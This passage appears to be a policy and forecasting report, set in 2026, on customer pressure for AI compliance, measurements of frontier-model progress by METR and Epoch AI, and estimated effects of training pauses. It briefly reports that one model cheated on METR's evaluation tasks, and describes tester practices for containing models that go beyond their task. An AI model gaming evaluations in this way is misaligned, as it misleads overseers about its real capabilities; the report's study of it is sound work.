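Business customers can press a supplier for safety measures before any regulator does. Sharma argues in *The EU AI Act deadline moved, vendor questionnaires will not* that many AI suppliers outside the EU will first encounter the AI Act in a customer's questionnaire. For example, a bank that buys software to screen job applicants might ask how the supplier tested it, who can override its decisions and what happens after a failure.

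Customers can make these demands well before the law applies. Suppose the bank renews its contract for two years in March 2027. The new contract will still be in force when the AI Act's high-risk duties begin in December 2027, so the bank wants evidence in March that the software will comply. Postponing the duties from August 2026 gave the supplier 16 more months to comply with the law, but only seven more to give the bank its evidence.

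Sharma runs a firm in this field and benefits if suppliers take the warning seriously. But the mechanism is plausible, because a buyer may have legal duties that it cannot meet without the supplier's help. In that case, the law is the original cause, and the customer passes the requirement on to the supplier. A supplier who lost a sale might blame the customer, while a survey of founders might count the same loss as an effect of regulation.

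Questionnaires can also waste time. If 40 customers each ask slightly different questions and each set takes 15 hours to answer, the supplier spends 600 hours without necessarily making its product safer. A certificate that all 40 accepted would remove most of that work, but the EU has not yet published most of the standards that such certificates would be based on.

AI companies make similar demands of their partners. After the July incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to follow a common set of practices. Testers should cut off internet access by default, check before each test that it is cut off, and stop any run in which the model goes beyond its task. Anthropic resumed hacking tests by outside organisations only with these practices in place.

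Customers have less reason to ask a frontier company to train its next model more slowly. A bank can demand proof that the model it buys is reliable, but it gains little from delaying a model it has not bought. If one company slows down and a rival offers a better model, the bank may switch. Nolan describes OpenAI and Anthropic as caught between these pressures, each trying to look more attentive to safety than the other without falling so far behind that its customers leave.

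## Whether progress at the frontier has slowed

OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted training in 2026, but the available measures show no lasting slowdown at the frontier, and most show progress speeding up. However, these measures are too imprecise to detect a delay of a few weeks, so forecasters have tried to calculate the effect of such delays instead.

### How METR and Epoch AI measure progress

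METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the non-profit, whose evaluators work inside Anthropic, measures the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI models then attempt the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to task length, measured by how long a person needs. The model's time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success.

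A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, though the model usually finishes much faster. METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work because each has a clear goal and software can score the result.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses many tests because the best models usually master any one of them within one to three years. To compare models from different years, Epoch uses the results of models that have taken both an old test and a new one to estimate how much harder the new one is. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

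### Before and after the 2023 pause letter

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that time horizons doubled about every 196 days across all models since 2019, every 131 days for models since 2023, and every 89 days for models since 2024. Time horizons grow about 3.6-fold a year if they double every 196 days, and almost sevenfold if they double every 131 days.

This is not a clean comparison of the years before and after the letter, because the 196-day figure includes the later years and METR has only three models from before 2023, which it tested on an older set of tasks. The estimate also depends on which tasks are used. On the old set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days rather than 131.

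The best models improved by 6 points a year on Epoch's index between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year since the first ones appeared in September 2024. Epoch's trend begins with GPT-4, which OpenAI launched in the same month as the letter, so it does not measure how fast AI was improving before then.

The letter asked laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No model on the index beat GPT-4 for 50 weeks, a record run according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The letter may not have caused this, because OpenAI's rivals were still catching up. Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 119.5 in July 2023, compared with 126.2 for GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus took the lead in February 2024 by 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score.

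Progress on the index sped up 18 months after the letter, probably for technical reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the early results on each of four measures and checked how well each curve predicted the later results. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as the others.

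The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine learning problems, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where software can easily check answers and companies have concentrated their training. Progress on less clearly defined work may have sped up less.

### After July 2026

Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 on Epoch's index on 9 June 2026. No model had beaten it in the data that Epoch downloaded on 1 September, 12 weeks later. Over the previous year, models had set a new record about every six and a half weeks.

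The August training pauses can explain little of this gap, because most of it had passed before they could have affected a release. The US government's restrictions on Anthropic's models and on GPT-5.6 came earlier and could have contributed, but the gap may also be due to chance. Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model in July that came within 1.5 points of the record.

The gap then closed when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that autumn, after pausing much of the work on it in August. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a score of 166 for the model. Epoch's trend line, fitted to models up to June, reached 166 in late September, so Astra arrived roughly on trend, though OpenAI might have released it sooner without the pause. The comparison is slightly imprecise because scores shift by about a point when Epoch updates the index.

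Progress continued in November. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a separate index but still came second to Claude Fable 5.2. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, to be substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

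METR made that judgement on 23 September, nearly seven weeks before Anthropic released the model. A chart of public models could therefore show a slowdown caused only by later release dates.

METR's time horizons are of little use for measuring progress after July, because METR has too few tasks long enough to test the best models. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about 17 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more.

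GPT-5.6 Sol posed a different measurement problem because it cheated. METR estimated its time horizon at about 11 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures reliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) added that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

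The best evidence from inside a company comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They found that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, as measured by Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

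Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion. The estimate is an average over a year, so a few slow weeks in August could go unnoticed.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

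Companies rarely publish what a training run costs, so spending is harder to track. Todd infers from the price of Mythos, about five times higher than before, that the model may be about five times larger (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). Spending would also take time to reflect a decision to slow down, because companies order chips and data centres long before they use them. A decision made in August 2026 would barely affect that year's spending.

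OpenAI's data suggests the same trend as Anthropic's. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a chart of how accurately models predict text after pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) say in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that the chart shows "remarkable acceleration over the past year or so".

### How forecasts from 2025 fared

Progress has beaten at least two prominent forecasts from 2025. In March of that year, METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the month before, had a horizon of about an hour, so at that rate the best model of April 2026 would have reached a little over four hours. Mythos Preview reached about 17 hours, and even the bottom of its confidence interval was twice the forecast.

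The AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, which many readers considered extreme, imagined AI companies rapidly automating their own research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's findings that AI now makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. The calculation assumes that AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times that rate. The result puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario.

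The project's later forecasts were too cautious. In August 2026, even its most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress this much by November. The team now expects AI research to be fully automated in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development substantially. By fully automated, they mean that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

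Forecasters in 2025 already knew about the safety debate and could allow for it. Progress was faster than they expected, so the debate probably did not cause a large slowdown they had not anticipated. But their forecasts were off by many months, which makes them too inaccurate to detect a slowdown of a few weeks.

### How large a slowdown the data could reveal

A steeper trend does not prove that the debate had no effect. Suppose the best models used to improve by 6 points a year and would now improve by 16 without any safety work, but safety work reduces this to 14. An observer would see progress accelerate from 6 points to 14 and might conclude that nothing had held it back. The debate could also have raised the 16-point rate itself, if it helped to create the leading laboratories.

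A small delay would be hard to detect in Epoch's data. For early December 2026, the trend predicts a score of 168.8 for a new record-setting model, and the range that should contain 90% of such models starts at 165.2. A model would therefore have to score about 3.6 points below the trend to look unusual.

| Delay to the frontier | Shortfall at 14 points a year |
|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.1 points |
| 2 weeks | 0.5 points |
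| 6 weeks | 1.6 points |
| 3 months | 3.5 points |

A single model would have to be about three months late to stand out. Similarly, Todd says that an unexpectedly good model may be a fluke or the result of one unusually large training run.

A lasting slowdown would take time to show up. If the pace of progress had halved on 1 August 2026, the frontier would be 3.5 points below the trend six months later. If the pace had fallen by a quarter, the gap would take a year to reach 3.5 points. Several disappointing models in a row would give an earlier warning than a single one.

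Time horizons are even less precise. The upper end of the confidence interval for Mythos Preview is about 6.5 times the lower end, a difference of 2.7 doublings. At METR's current doubling time of 129 days, that is nearly a year of progress. These data can rule out a slowdown that lasted for years and cancelled most progress, but they cannot distinguish a six-week delay from no delay.

### Calculating the delays

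The AI Futures Project uses a computer model to estimate effects too small to observe. In December 2026, Lifland published the project's median estimates for the steps Anthropic had announced and for the longer waiting period Dario Amodei wants the law to require.

| Step | Milestone | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period, kept throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
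| 14-day waiting period, kept throughout | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months |

The model simulates recursive self-improvement. It combines computing power and better methods into one quantity, effective compute, and estimates how much a company needs to automate each kind of work.

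In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer to estimate when AI will automate coding by extrapolating from how much it already speeds up software engineers. Their model also requires an estimate of AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing worthwhile experiments.

A short waiting period has a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse, according to Gould and Bostock (2026) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They ran the same forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delay is longer than one waiting period because the wait recurs with each new AI model, and slower research on one also holds back the next.

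Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hopes for. A government agency could lengthen the waiting period under his plan, but Lifland's estimates for a wait of 60 to 90 days may be too high. Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, whereas Amodei would apply it only to models with significantly greater capabilities.

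All these figures are uncertain. Lifland describes the estimates for the longer waiting period as medians of wide distributions, and thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. The model's predicted dates are especially sensitive to its assumptions. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant in which AI is slower to learn to judge whether a gain on a test is a real improvement. This change moved the predicted automation of nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029.

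The estimated delays may be more reliable than the forecast dates. Each delay is the difference between a calculation with the rule and one without it, so some errors affect both equally and cancel out, but others would not. For example, if AI helps researchers less than the forecasters think, making them use an older model slows them less, and a waiting period causes a shorter delay than estimated.

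### A toy example of a late training run

A simple example with invented numbers shows why postponing one training run by six weeks can delay dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

Suppose a company's models will become dangerous after they gain another 60 points of capability. Everyday research, such as finding better ways to train existing models, adds 1 point a week. A large pretraining run takes ten weeks and adds 10 points when it finishes. The new model then helps the researchers work 10% faster, so they add 1.1 points a week.

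| | Run starts now | Run starts six weeks late |
|---|---|---|
| Run finishes | Week 10 | Week 16 |
| Points from research by then | 10 | 16 |
| Points from the run | 10 | 10 |
| Points still needed | 40 | 34 |
| Further weeks at 1.1 points a week | 36.4 | 30.9 |
| Models become dangerous | Week 46.4 | Week 46.9 |

The six-week delay postpones the danger by about four days. The researchers add 6 points while they wait for the new model and could have added 6.6 with its help, so the company only has to make up the missing 0.6 points.

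The delay would be longer if the new model helped more. If it made research 50% faster, starting six weeks late would delay research by two weeks. If the company also stopped all research for those six weeks, the delay would be the full six weeks.

It would also lose the full six weeks if it needed only 20 more points instead of 60, because the models would become dangerous as soon as the run finished, whether that was in week 10 or week 16. Someone who expects the next large model to be dangerous should therefore expect postponing the run to gain more time than Lifland's estimate suggests.

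A company can also shorten the delay by giving the unused computing power to its researchers. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and was moving on to the next stage of their training, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders cannot tell without knowing the original schedule.

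### Is six weeks a long time?

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in comparison with the gaps between competitors, so his description need not conflict with an effect of two or three days. He wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic's nearest rival were three months behind, six weeks would be almost half of Anthropic's lead.

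Lifland instead asks how much later dangerous capabilities will arrive. Both men can be right, because a company can give up much of its lead while delaying those capabilities by no more than a few days. Amodei's comparison is a good measure of how much the delay could hurt Anthropic, but Lifland's is better for measuring how much time it gives everyone else to prepare.

They may still disagree about how much the delay slows Anthropic itself. A delay of two or three days out of 42 would mean that continuing research makes up for more than 90% of the lost time, which is much more than Amodei expects. Amodei may be thinking of when the next model will be ready, which would explain part of the difference.

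Lifland's estimate covers only the late pretraining run, but Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety and security. Moving them away from everyday research matters because that research makes up for a late run. In the toy example, if research also slowed by 10% during the six weeks, the delay would double to about eight days.
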